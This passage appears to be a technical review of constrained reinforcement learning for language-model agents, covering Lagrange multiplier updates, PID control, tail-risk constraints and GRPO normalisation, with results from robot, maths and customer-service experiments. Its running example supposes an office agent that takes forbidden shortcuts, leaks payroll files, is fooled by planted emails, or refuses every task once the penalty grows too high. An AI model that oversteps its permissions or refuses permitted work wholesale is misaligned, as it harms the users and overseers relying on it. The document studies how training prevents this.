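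Each per-turn multiplier also has very little data. Even if all 512 episodes in a batch reach a given turn, an agent at the 0.05% limit commits a violation there only about once in four batches. If episodes vary in length and 5% of them reach turn 20, about 26 episodes inform λ₂₀, and an agent at the limit commits a violation there about once in 77 batches. With the earlier step size of 10, a batch with one violation has a measured rate of 3.8% and raises λ₂₀ by 0.38. A batch without one lowers it by 0.005, so its value would mostly depend on how recently a violation happened to occur.

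Dividing by all 512 episodes would make the estimate less noisy but loosen the limit. The 95% of episodes that ended earlier would contribute a cost of zero, so episodes that reached turn 20 could have a 1% risk there and still meet the limit. No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with a multiplier for each turn.

### A multiplier for each type of violation

Splitting the constraint by type of violation, as PPO-LTL does with its rules, avoids some of these problems, because emailing a file without permission means much the same thing in every task. The office agent could have a budget of 0.5% of episodes for unauthorised emails, 0.3% for shared folders and 0.2% for deleted records, each with its own multiplier. If it meets all three, at most 1% of its episodes contain any of these violations.

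The critic must forecast each violation type separately, and the policy update subtracts each cost advantage multiplied by its own λ. There is again less data for each type, since a 0.2% budget corresponds to about one deletion per batch. Costs could instead be split by tool, although a file-sharing tool can cause both trivial and serious harm.

Engineers often keep such costs separate. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records three separate costs for a data centre's local power grid: power imbalance, overheated servers and unfinished computing work. CLAUSE, a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, uses several multipliers with language-model agents, but they apply to limits on resources.

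When there are several constraints, fixed multipliers can fail even if they are well chosen. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. It should spend as much of the remaining time as it can at a point between them, which it has to cross to change regions. The middle point earns a reward of 1 per step, and each region earns a reward equal to its multiplier. If one region has a higher multiplier, the agent never visits the other. If the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the middle every second step and spends only half its time in the regions, when it needs to spend two-thirds. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so nothing steers training toward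 the right one.

Their solution is to include the multipliers in what the agent observes and keep updating them after training. Training covers many values of λ, so one policy learns how to behave at each of them. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then satisfy every constraint with probability one. For the office agent, each update would have to cover many episodes, because 20 turns are too few to estimate a 1% violation rate. The agent could then become more cautious after a run of violations without retraining, but only if someone supplied reliable cost labels during deployment. The method was developed for control problems, and no one has published a test of it on language-model agents.

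### Multipliers that depend on the state

The agent can be within its 1% budget overall even though each planted email carries a 20% risk of a leak. A state-dependent multiplier, λ(s), could be high after a planted email and close to zero elsewhere.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, developed ALaM, a method for simulated control that gives each state its own multiplier. Let F(s) be the expected future cost from state s. Their constraint is F(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state, instead of a limit on the average. They argue that a single multiplier makes agents too cautious in safe states and too careless in dangerous ones. There are too many states to list a multiplier for each, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs its multiplier, λ(s).

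Earlier multiplier networks were trained with ordinary gradient steps, which raise λ(s) wherever F(s) is over the limit. But all states share the network's weights, so changing λ at one state affects its value at others. After one payroll leak, such a network might raise λ for every transcript that mentions payroll, including authorised work. Once the agent learns to avoid a dangerous situation, the network gets no more examples of it, and the learned penalty may be lost. These errors add to the oscillation that can occur even with a single multiplier.

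ALaM makes two changes. It adds a penalty of (ρ/2)F(s)² to the policy's loss when the constraint fails, so the effective weight on cost is λ(s) + ρF(s). With λ = 1, ρ = 5 and F = 0.1, the weight is 1.5 straight away, before λ has changed. ALaM then trains the network to match a target,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

This is the usual dual update applied to each state, with F(s) replacing the measured excess over the budget. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

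Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, while the ordinary multiplier network oscillated widely and lost return. ALaM also oscillated more when gradient steps replaced the target. In a task with obstacles, ALaM's multipliers rose around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which matches the robot's longer braking distance. The ordinary network gave high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

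The researchers relaxed the limit from 0 to 0.1 to prevent excessive caution, so the trained agents did not satisfy the strict constraint. The convergence proof also assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex, which is unlikely to hold for a language model. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise replaces the constraint on the average with constraints on individual states, again for control tasks.

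Neither method appears to have been applied to language-model agents. A multiplier network for the office agent would have to learn from the same five violations per batch as the cost critic, and it would inherit the critic's errors through F(s). If the critic predicted 0.01 for every state, the target would raise λ by the same amount in every state, and the network would be no better than a single multiplier.

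### Constraining the worst turn

A simpler alternative keeps one constraint and one multiplier but replaces the sum of the turn costs with something close to their maximum. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, use

C = (1/k) ln[(1/T) Σₜ exp(kcₜ)],

where T is the number of steps. A small k gives roughly the average cost and a large k gives roughly the highest. Suppose a judge scores each of the office agent's turns from 0 to 1 for risk. One episode scores 0.05 on all 20 turns, and another scores 1 on a single turn and 0 on the rest. Both add up to 1. With k = 20, the value Tan and colleagues use within an episode, the first episode has a cost of 0.05 and the second 0.85.

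The researchers trained a small drone to fly between pillars. They measured how well each kind of total separated flights with a collision from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smooth maximum scored 0.998 and the sum 0.697. The smooth maximum also stayed close to the true maximum when flights became twice as long, while the sum changed considerably.

Limits on the sum were hard to choose. With a limit of 5, the drone reached its goal in 10.3% of flights. With a limit of 40, it reached the goal in 97.7% but hit something in 92.75%. With the smooth maximum, it reached the goal in 100% and hit something in 0.44%, but those runs also used a different optimisation method, so the form of the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

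No published work has tested this approach on language-model agents. It would change nothing for costs that are always 0 or 1, because the highest turn cost is 1 whenever an episode contains a violation, which is the same as the office agent's existing label. It could help with graded costs, where many trivial steps can add up to the same total as one serious step.

### Showing the agent its remaining budget

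Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do without a multiplier. Their method tracks how much of the budget remains in the current episode and includes that number in the agent's observations. With γ = 1, the remaining budget z follows

z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

The agent earns its normal reward while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, every remaining step brings a large fixed penalty. This happens in the environment, so a developer can use any reinforcement learning algorithm. The limit applies to every episode, not just to the average. Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose expected task cost is finite stays within budget with probability one.

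In a test with a simulated double pendulum, two methods that constrain average cost met the budget by offsetting high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others. Sauté RL avoided this. Without access to z, the remaining budget, the Sauté RL agent left part of the budget unused and did the task worse, apparently because it could not adjust its risk to what was left. In a harder robot navigation task, a few Sauté RL episodes still exceeded the budget. Each result came from five seeds with 100 test episodes per policy. That is too few to confirm a guarantee, since even 500 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of 0.6%.

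The method suits the office agent badly if the only cost is a single unauthorised action. An episode cannot contain a fraction of a violation, so a strict budget has to be 0. Then z stays at 0 until the violation happens, so it gives no warning. Afterwards the penalty is the same whether the agent leaks one more file or ten, so training does not discourage further leaks. The remaining budget is more informative for costs that build up, such as the number of confidential folders opened or the step costs in TraCeS.

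A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), claims that tracking the budget also helps with average constraints. It proposes adjusting the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the agent is learning.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) adapts Sauté RL to single chatbot replies. Its system, InferenceGuard, does not change the language model's weights. It generates several candidate continuations at a time, and a small critic predicts whether each will finish within a harm budget. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The Alpaca-7B result is well short of the "almost surely" in the title because the proof concerns an optimal policy, while the system searches only a limited number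 of continuations. Methods that selected replies with a Lagrange multiplier sometimes had a reasonable average cost, but more of their replies exceeded the budget.

Ji and colleagues also found that tracking the budget didn't help methods that choose one token at a time. The tracker has no influence until the budget runs out, and by then it's too late to recover. The office agent's 0-or-1 cost has the same problem.

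With multi-turn agents, researchers have so far used the idea to track resources such as tool calls, tokens and turns. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining tool calls and tokens while searching for an answer, without training the model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes the number of turns used and remaining in the prompt during training. With PPO, the critic receives the same information as the agent. It needs the turn counts because the chance of success depends on how many turns are left.

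Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed test in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing Python over many turns, and on a text-based grid world. At every turn, the prompt included the total and remaining budget in tokens, tool calls or steps. Even with this information, untrained models struggled to finish within budget, and training that penalised overspending worked substantially better than training on task success with the same prompts. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training.

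One of the eleven training objectives limits how often the agent overspends, with a separate multiplier for each size of budget. If all the budgets shared one constraint, the agent could overspend often on tight budgets and compensate by rarely overspending on generous ones. Lamb and colleagues cap each multiplier at 1, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. That may be reasonable for tokens, but with the same cap the office agent would never score lower for succeeding through an unauthorised action than for failing. A fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget was generally best at preventing overspending, ahead of the learned multipliers.

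Resource use is also easier to track than violations. The system can count tokens after every turn, while a judge may not find an unauthorised action until after the episode ends. Telling an agent that it is allowed one more violation might encourage it to commit one.

### Rare but severe harm

The most serious objection to an average constraint is that an agent can satisfy it despite a small number of terrible episodes. Sootla and colleagues point out that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be good enough. Suppose a misdirected calendar invitation has a cost of 1 and a payroll leak to a competitor has a cost of 100. If one agent misdirects an invitation in 10% of its episodes and another leaks payroll data in 0.1%, both have an average cost of 0.1 per episode.

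A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, P(C > b) ≤ δ. The developer can implement it by assigning a cost of 1 to every episode above that level and 0 to every other episode, then using the ordinary dual update. The office agent's 1% budget is already a chance constraint, as is the limit on overspending in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. The developer could add another for severe leaks only, with a much lower δ, but compliance would be hard to measure because a limit of one leak in 100,000 episodes allows only about one leak every 195 batches.

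A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR),

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) },

which averages the worst 1 − α of episodes. At α = 0.99, the agent that misdirects invitations has a CVaR of 1 and the one that leaks payroll data has a CVaR of 10, so a limit of 2 would accept only the first. If every violation has a cost of 1, CVaR adds nothing. At α = 0.9, for example, a violation rate of 1% gives a CVaR of 0.1, and limiting one is the same as limiting the other.

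Very few episodes provide the training signal for a tail constraint. The worst 1% of a batch is about five episodes, and 60% of batches from the second agent would contain no leak. Sootla and colleagues tried a CVaR constraint to approximate a limit on every episode. It failed on a simulated robot arm and was more competitive on navigation, but many episodes still exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's direct constraint on the worst episodes also failed where hazards were dense. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs for single chatbot replies, but tail constraints on unauthorised actions seem untested in language-model agents with tools.

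Supporters of average constraints can reply that an average is the right measure when every violation does similar harm and the total is what matters. If some violations are much worse, the developer can give them higher costs or separate budgets. But higher costs make the dual update noisier. One leak with a cost of 100 adds about 0.2 to the average of a 512-episode batch, roughly twice the budget in the example above.

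A limit on every episode avoids the averaging but is too strict for some tasks, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that samples from its full distribution also cannot guarantee that it will meet such a limit, because every sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability, including one that leaks the file. To make a particular leak impossible, the developer has to block it outside the model, for example with an email tool that cannot send payroll files to outside addresses. This works however rare the attempt is, but only for harms that a program can recognise.

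## Why does the multiplier oscillate or stop working, and what steadies it?

Suppose every task offers the office agent the same forbidden shortcut, such as copying figures from a folder it has no permission to open. Taking the shortcut raises its chance of completing the task from 60% to 80%. An episode with the shortcut scores 0.8 − λ on average, and one without it scores 0.6. The best policy therefore always takes the shortcut if λ is below 0.2 and never takes it if λ is above 0.2. The budget allows the shortcut in 1% of episodes, but no value of λ makes that rate better than all others, since even at exactly 0.2 every rate from 0% to 100% scores the same.

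If the algorithm found the best policy after every dual update, λ would never settle. With λ starting at 0.15 and the earlier step size of 10, the agent takes the shortcut in every episode, so the measured rate is 100% and λ rises by 10 × 0.99 to 10.05. The agent then stops taking the shortcut, and λ falls by 0.1 per update until it returns to 0.15 after 99 updates and the cycle repeats. The average rate over the cycle is 1%. Of the 100 policies, 99 never take the shortcut, and their task success is only 0.2 percentage points below the ideal policy's. The other policy takes it in every episode, so a developer who saved that checkpoint would deploy an agent that takes the shortcut at 100 times the budgeted rate.

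The switch is less abrupt in practice because real tasks differ. If the shortcut's benefit were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 across tasks, the optimal policy's violation rate would fall gradually as λ rose, reaching 1% at λ = 0.396. But λ can still oscillate, because the policy takes time to adjust to each change in λ.

### Lag, noise and old data

Each round of training changes the policy only slightly. Suppose that each policy update changes the log-odds of taking the shortcut, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.2 − λ. λ rises while the violation rate p is above 1%, so it peaks when the rate has fallen back to 1%. By then λ is well above 0.2, so the rate keeps falling. The rate is lowest when λ has dropped back to 0.2, and λ keeps falling until the rate has climbed back to 1%.

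The multiplier therefore lags behind the violation rate by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in simulated robots and recognised it from control engineering as typical of badly tuned integral control. An integral controller responds to the accumulated error. The ordinary dual update does the same because, apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget.

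For small swings around 1%, the period in this example is

2π / √(ηp(1 − p)) = 2π / √(10 × 0.0099) ≈ 20 updates.

If the rate swings between 0.5% and 1.5%, λ swings between about 0.04 and 0.36. The two update rules do not damp these swings.

Old data makes the swings grow. Office episodes take different amounts of time, so a training system may start new ones before the slowest have finished. Some transcripts in a batch then come from an earlier version of the model. If the cost used to set λ is one update out of date, each swing in the example becomes about 2.6 times as large as the one before, until the floor at zero or the limits on the rate stop the growth. Sampling error typically moves λ by about another 0.04 per update, a fifth of the value it needs to hold.

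A smaller step size η makes the multiplier λ less sensitive to noise but slower to react. Stooke and colleagues point out that earlier convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. As a result, many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In their tests, raising the step size shortened the oscillations and eventually removed them. But λ then jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robots earned less reward.

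### PID control

Their solution adds two terms to the dual update, borrowed from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use in thermostats and motors. After each batch, the algorithm calculates

Δ = J_C − d,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),
λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The integral term, K_I I, is the ordinary dual update, with K_I in place of η. The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds only to the latest excess and becomes zero as soon as the rate returns to the budget. The derivative term, K_D D, responds to increases in cost, even within the budget. It can't go below zero, so it never reduces λ when cost falls.

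Suppose K_P = 20, K_I = 10 and K_D = 10, and the office agent is at its 1% budget with an integral term of 0.2. The measured rate then rises to 3%. The integral term rises to 0.4, the proportional term adds 0.4 and the derivative term adds 0.2, so λ is 1.0 instead of the 0.4 that the ordinary update would give. If the next batch is back at 1%, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero and λ falls to 0.4.

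In the shortcut example, adding the proportional term with K_P = 20 shrinks each small swing to about a ninth of the previous one. Even when the cost data is one update old, each swing is less than half the size of the one before. The integral term is still needed because the proportional and derivative terms are zero when the rate is steady at the budget. With the proportional term alone, λ could stay at 0.2 only if the agent's violation rate stayed at 2%.

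Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO on Safety Gym, where simulated robots move around hazards. The ordinary update produced oscillations or slow overshoot in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I, while returns stayed high. In the example they show, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise in cost near the limit. They also kept separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic trained on r − λc would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed, and PID control can change λ quickly.

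The new proportional and derivative terms are sensitive to noise. Two batches with two and eight violations can easily come from the same office agent, but with K_P = 20 their proportional terms differ by 0.23, which is more than the whole multiplier in the shortcut example. OmniSafe's code therefore uses moving averages in both terms and measures the derivative over several updates instead of one. If each new batch contributes 5% to the average, the noise in the proportional term falls by 84%, but so does the term's response to an oscillation with a 20-update period. Smoothing therefore helps only when the oscillations are much slower than the noise.

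Suitable weights also depend on the units of cost and reward. FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, defaults to weights of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 for the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and to a cost limit of 10. With those weights, exceeding a 1% budget by two percentage points would add only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term, so a developer can't copy them for that budget. Changing the reward for a completed task from 1 to 10 would also move the switching point in the shortcut example from 0.2 to 2.

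Stooke and colleagues account for the different units of reward and cost by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equally large effects on the update. In their tests, training was almost identical when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller. This may work less well when violations are rare. With only five in a batch, much of the cost gradient is noise, and the scaling would give that noise as much influence as the reward.

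Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. In a navigation task with a simulated car, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without it. No Lagrangian method converged on their simulated robot arm. These are all simulated control tasks, though the paper on CMPO, a method for multi-turn agents, also tests PID control.

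### How close automatic updates come to the best multiplier

A developer who knew the right value of λ in advance could hold it constant and avoid the oscillation. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared this ideal with updating λ automatically. They trained PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the return available at each level of cost.

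The multiplier corresponds to the slope of this curve. In the shortcut example, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.2, so a tiny change in λ can move the agent from one end to the other. The curves for the robot tasks varied in shape. In one navigation task, return rose steeply until cost reached about 20 and barely rose after that, while in another the slope was fairly constant. The best λ therefore depended on both the task and the cost limit.

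The experiments used two cost limits for each task and compared the fixed multiplier that looked best with the ordinary dual update and PID control, using ten random seeds per method. The counts below are derived from the average results for the 16 combinations of task and limit. A method counts as best if it had the highest return among those within the limit.

| Method | Average cost within limit | Best method |
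|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary dual update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID control | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the one remaining case, no method met the limit. The ordinary update's four failures all occurred at a limit of 25, which it exceeded by less than 3 each time. Automatic updates thus did at least as well as a carefully chosen constant on these tasks. However, the constant was not a true upper bound, because Spoor and colleagues chose it from smoothed curves and the results varied widely between seeds. On one running task with a limit of 400, the constant's cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428. They also tested PID control with only one small setting for the weights and no derivative term.

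Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update rule is consistently better. They ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, because a method that meets the limit on average may still exceed it in individual runs.

### A token budget for language models

The dual update has worked well for language models when the cost is easy to measure. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained models to solve mathematics problems while keeping the average answer within B tokens. Their update is

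λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a cap Λ,

where L̄ is the average length in the latest batch.

At first they also used (L − B)/B as each answer's cost, where L is the answer's length and B is the budget. This rewards shortening an answer that is already within budget. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens before the model recovered. They then set the cost of every answer within budget to zero, but still used the full average length in the dual update, and training became stable.

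With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the method cut another 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length on four mathematics benchmarks from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Results at a budget of 1,500 tokens hardly changed when the step size varied tenfold. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model stayed near the budget in training but averaged 1,643 tokens on the benchmarks. The constraint applied to the training problems, and the benchmarks included harder problems and allowed much longer answers.

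The researchers also tried three fixed multipliers at the 1,000-token budget. A λ of 0.01 left answers at 2,897 tokens. A λ of 0.05 shortened them to 1,528 tokens but lowered accuracy to 41.5%, compared with 47.1% for the adaptive method. The researchers didn't test any values between 0.01 and 0.05, and one of those might work better.

Length is also easier to control than unauthorised actions because a model can shorten its answers gradually. The convergence proof in *LACONIC* assumes that average length changes continuously with λ. The shortcut example breaks that assumption because its violation rate jumps from 100% to 0% at λ = 0.2. All the experiments in *LACONIC* used single answers, not agents with tools.

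### When the agent can't meet the budget

Sometimes no useful policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose the office agent completes 60% of the tasks it attempts, and planted emails fool it in 2% of attempts, whatever the value of λ. That exceeds the budget of 1%, so λ rises by 0.1 at every update. An attempted task scores 0.6 − 0.02λ on average, while a refused one scores 0. Once λ passes 30, after about 300 updates, the agent scores highest by refusing every task.

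Attempting half the tasks would meet the budget exactly, but the agent switches behavior at a multiplier of 30, as it did at 0.2 for the shortcut. The multiplier may swing around 30 while the agent alternates between attempting every task and attempting none.

If λ is capped at 10, the agent keeps working, λ stays at the cap, and the violation rate remains at 2%. If the cap is 100, the agent may stop acting. By setting the cap, the developer decides how many completed tasks they would give up to prevent one violation. A multiplier that stays at its cap also suggests that the budget is unrealistic, the cost labels are wrong, or the agent lacks a skill it needs.

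*LACONIC* caps the multiplier so that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. If the token budget is B and the longest possible answer has L_max tokens, the cap is B/(L_max − B). With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1/3. The longest correct answer has a cost of 3, so at the cap it scores 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, the same as a wrong answer within budget. Like Lamb and colleagues' cap of 1, this cap suits limits on tokens but not on unauthorised actions, which need a cap above 1.

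Stability also depends on where the code applies the cap. OmniSafe's PID controller, with its normalisation options turned off, caps the final λ but not the integral term inside it. If the office agent spent 100 updates at a 5% violation rate with K_I = 10, the integral term would rise by 40 even if the cap held λ at 2. Once the violations stopped, the integral would fall by only 0.1 per update, so λ would stay at its cap for roughly another 380 updates. Control engineers call this integral windup. *LACONIC* avoids it by capping the stored multiplier.

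Dividing the policy objective by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from destabilising training, but it doesn't help when the agent can't meet the cost budget. It leaves the relative weights of reward and cost unchanged, so at λ = 30 the agent has as much reason to refuse its tasks as it would without the division. Stooke and colleagues used this division in all their Lagrangian runs, including the baselines, so their results don't show how much it helps.

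A constraint that the agent can't satisfy can also interfere with the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* makes the multipliers and the weight on reward add up to 1. An impossible constraint may take most of that total, and the paper warns that progress on the others can then stop completely. For this reason, its mathematics experiments required 95% correct answers from the largest model but only 75% from the smallest.

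### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

GRPO can stop λ from working even when the budget is realistic. Take a group of eight episodes in which the office agent always completes the task but commits a violation once. If the algorithm combines reward and cost first, seven episodes score 1 and the other scores 1 − λ. The violating episode is 7λ/8 below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is √7λ/8. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

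−(7λ/8) / (√7λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The multiplier cancels out, so a violation receives the same penalty at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 10. The dual update therefore can't reduce the penalty when the agent is under budget unless it reduces λ to zero.

The paper proves a general result about this effect. Let N_R and N_C be the directions in which the group's data would move the model to increase reward and cost. With S = r − λc and σ_S as its standard deviation within the group, the policy update is g = (N_R − λN_C)/σ_S. If the weight on reward stays at 1, its sensitivity to λ is

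∂g/∂λ = −N_C/σ_S + (N_R − λN_C) Cov(S, C)/σ_S³.

The term −N_C/σ_S is the intended stronger push against cost. The other term arises because λ also changes the standard deviation that divides the whole update. In the group above, every episode has the same reward, so N_R is zero and the two terms cancel exactly. The paper's full theorem covers weights that sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

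The paper argues that changing one multiplier alters the balance between reward and the other constraints. This happens across a batch because each group has its own denominator and λ affects some denominators more than others. It can't happen within a single group, where everything has the same denominator.

Normalising also cancels the weight on reward in groups without violations, because only reward varies there. When the office agent is at its budget, about 92% of its groups have no violations. These groups would push for task completion at full strength even if the dual update had cut the weight on reward to 0.01.

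*LACONIC* combines reward and cost before normalising, so it has the same problem when every answer in a group is correct. The penalty on longer answers is then equally strong for any positive λ. This may have contributed to the early collapse to very short answers, although the paper attributes it to the cost formula.

### Normalising reward and cost separately

Constrained GRPO calculates separate normalised advantages for reward and cost, then combines them using the multipliers. In the group where every episode succeeds, the reward advantage is zero and the violating episode gets a combined advantage of −2.65λ, so halving λ now halves the penalty. Groups without a violation still provide no cost signal, but they no longer override the weight on reward.

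Normalising reward and cost separately doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose four of eight episodes succeed, one of them through a violation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for reward and 0.33 for cost. After normalising, succeeding through a violation is worse than failing without one once λ exceeds 0.66, rather than 1. If seven of the eight succeed, still with one violation, the threshold is 1 again. The penalty for a violation, relative to the reward for completing the task, therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds. The dual update can still find a λ that meets the budget, but the resulting policy may not earn the most reward possible within that budget.

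Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid this distortion. In the example where every episode succeeds, the violating episode would get −0.875λ, and λ would keep its original meaning. The paper's experiments don't include this alternative.

Its simplest test used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a budget of 1% for each type of violation. When reward and cost were combined before normalisation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. When reward and cost were normalised separately, the violation rates rose towards the 1% limits, and the agent reached the goal more reliably across five seeds.

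A sweep of fixed weights isolates the cause because it has no dual update. The researchers trained agents with nine fixed penalty weights for lava, ranging from 0 to 1. When they combined the scores before normalising them, a weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, as the −2.65 calculation would suggest. When they normalised the scores separately, visits fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agents reached the goal more often.

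The other two tests trained language models on single outputs. In the driving test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four seconds of movement at a time. The constraints required 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and go in the right direction. In the mathematics test, models had to give short answers to school problems while meeting minimum rates for correctness and format. The table gives the overall driving score, out of 1, and the share of correct mathematics answers for three model sizes.

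| Method | Driving, real scenes | Driving, synthetic scenes | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

Normalising separately beat combining first in every column. PPO-Lagrangian, which has critics, did slightly better on synthetic driving scenes and with the largest mathematics model. The paper gives only one number per method for these two tests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

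In the driving runs, λ also lost its effect during training. When the scores were combined before normalisation, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but the model remained below the 99% target and kept making faster progress along the road. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and when collisions later increased, the weight moved to that constraint. On the real test scenes, however, the model stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of cases. In mathematics, the models met their correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training problems, but with separate normalisation they fell 4 to 10 points short on new ones.

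## What have experiments with multi-turn agents found so far?

Experiments that train multi-turn language-model systems under a Lagrangian constraint have mostly limited the resources the system uses, not the harm it does. Lamb and colleagues, for example, gave their agents budgets for tokens and tool calls. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned multiplier in more detail, using it to limit how often a customer-service agent gives away vouchers.

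### A limit on vouchers

The agent handles complaints about cold, missing or damaged meals for a food-delivery service. On each turn it writes its reasoning, a reply and an action, which is either to keep talking or to issue a voucher. It can't give refunds, and it may issue only one voucher per dialogue. A dialogue has a cost of 1 if it includes a voucher and 0 otherwise, and the budget allows vouchers in 30% of dialogues. Software reads the cost directly from the agent's action, so this constraint doesn't need a judge.

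A dialogue ends when the customer is satisfied or gives up, or when it reaches the maximum length, which is 15 rounds in the paper's main text but 10 in its list of settings. In the sample dialogues from trained agents, the agent replies six times.

A language model plays each customer, following one of 43 personality profiles drawn from real complaint records and one of four kinds of demand, such as insisting on a full refund or just wanting the restaurant to know. At the end of the conversation, it rates its satisfaction, and this rating is the agent's main reward. Another language model also grades each of the agent's replies against principles such as collecting the facts before offering compensation.

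The training algorithm is called cost-aware multi-turn policy optimisation (CMPO). It is a form of GRPO, so it has neither a reward critic nor a cost critic. The advantage of turn t in dialogue i is

A(i, t) = Norm(Oᵢ + Pᵢₜ − λvᵢₜ),

where O is the customer's final satisfaction, P is the grade for the turn, and v is 1 if the agent issues a voucher on that turn and 0 otherwise. Norm subtracts the mean of all the turn scores and divides by their standard deviation. A PID controller adjusts λ between 0 and 5.

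Gao and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on two sets of simulated customers. Most customers in the hard set want a refund and reject vouchers. Those in the easy set will accept other compensation or want only an acknowledgement. The table shows average satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of dialogues with a voucher. "Imitation" means supervised training on about 2,000 good dialogues.

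| Model | Satisfaction, hard | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Vouchers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 2.13 | 77.5% | 2.27 | 75.4% |
| 7B, imitation | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
| 7B, CMPO | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| 14B, untrained | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| 14B, imitation | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| 14B, CMPO | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The 7B model exceeded the 30% limit on both sets, and the 14B model stayed within it on both. These results are uncertain because each rate comes from 240 dialogues, with 80 customers tested three times each. Even if all 240 were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, and only the 34.6% rate differs from the limit by more than that.

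The untrained 14B model was already within the limit on the easy set. Training raised satisfaction there by more than a point and barely changed the voucher rate.

The 7B model may have given more vouchers on the easy set because more of those customers would take one. Its constraint applied to the average over all its training customers, so the rate for any one type could exceed 30%. The model playing the customers also changed, from Qwen2.5-32B in training to DeepSeek-V3.2 in the tests. In a training run with a 30% limit, the voucher rate settled at about 28%.

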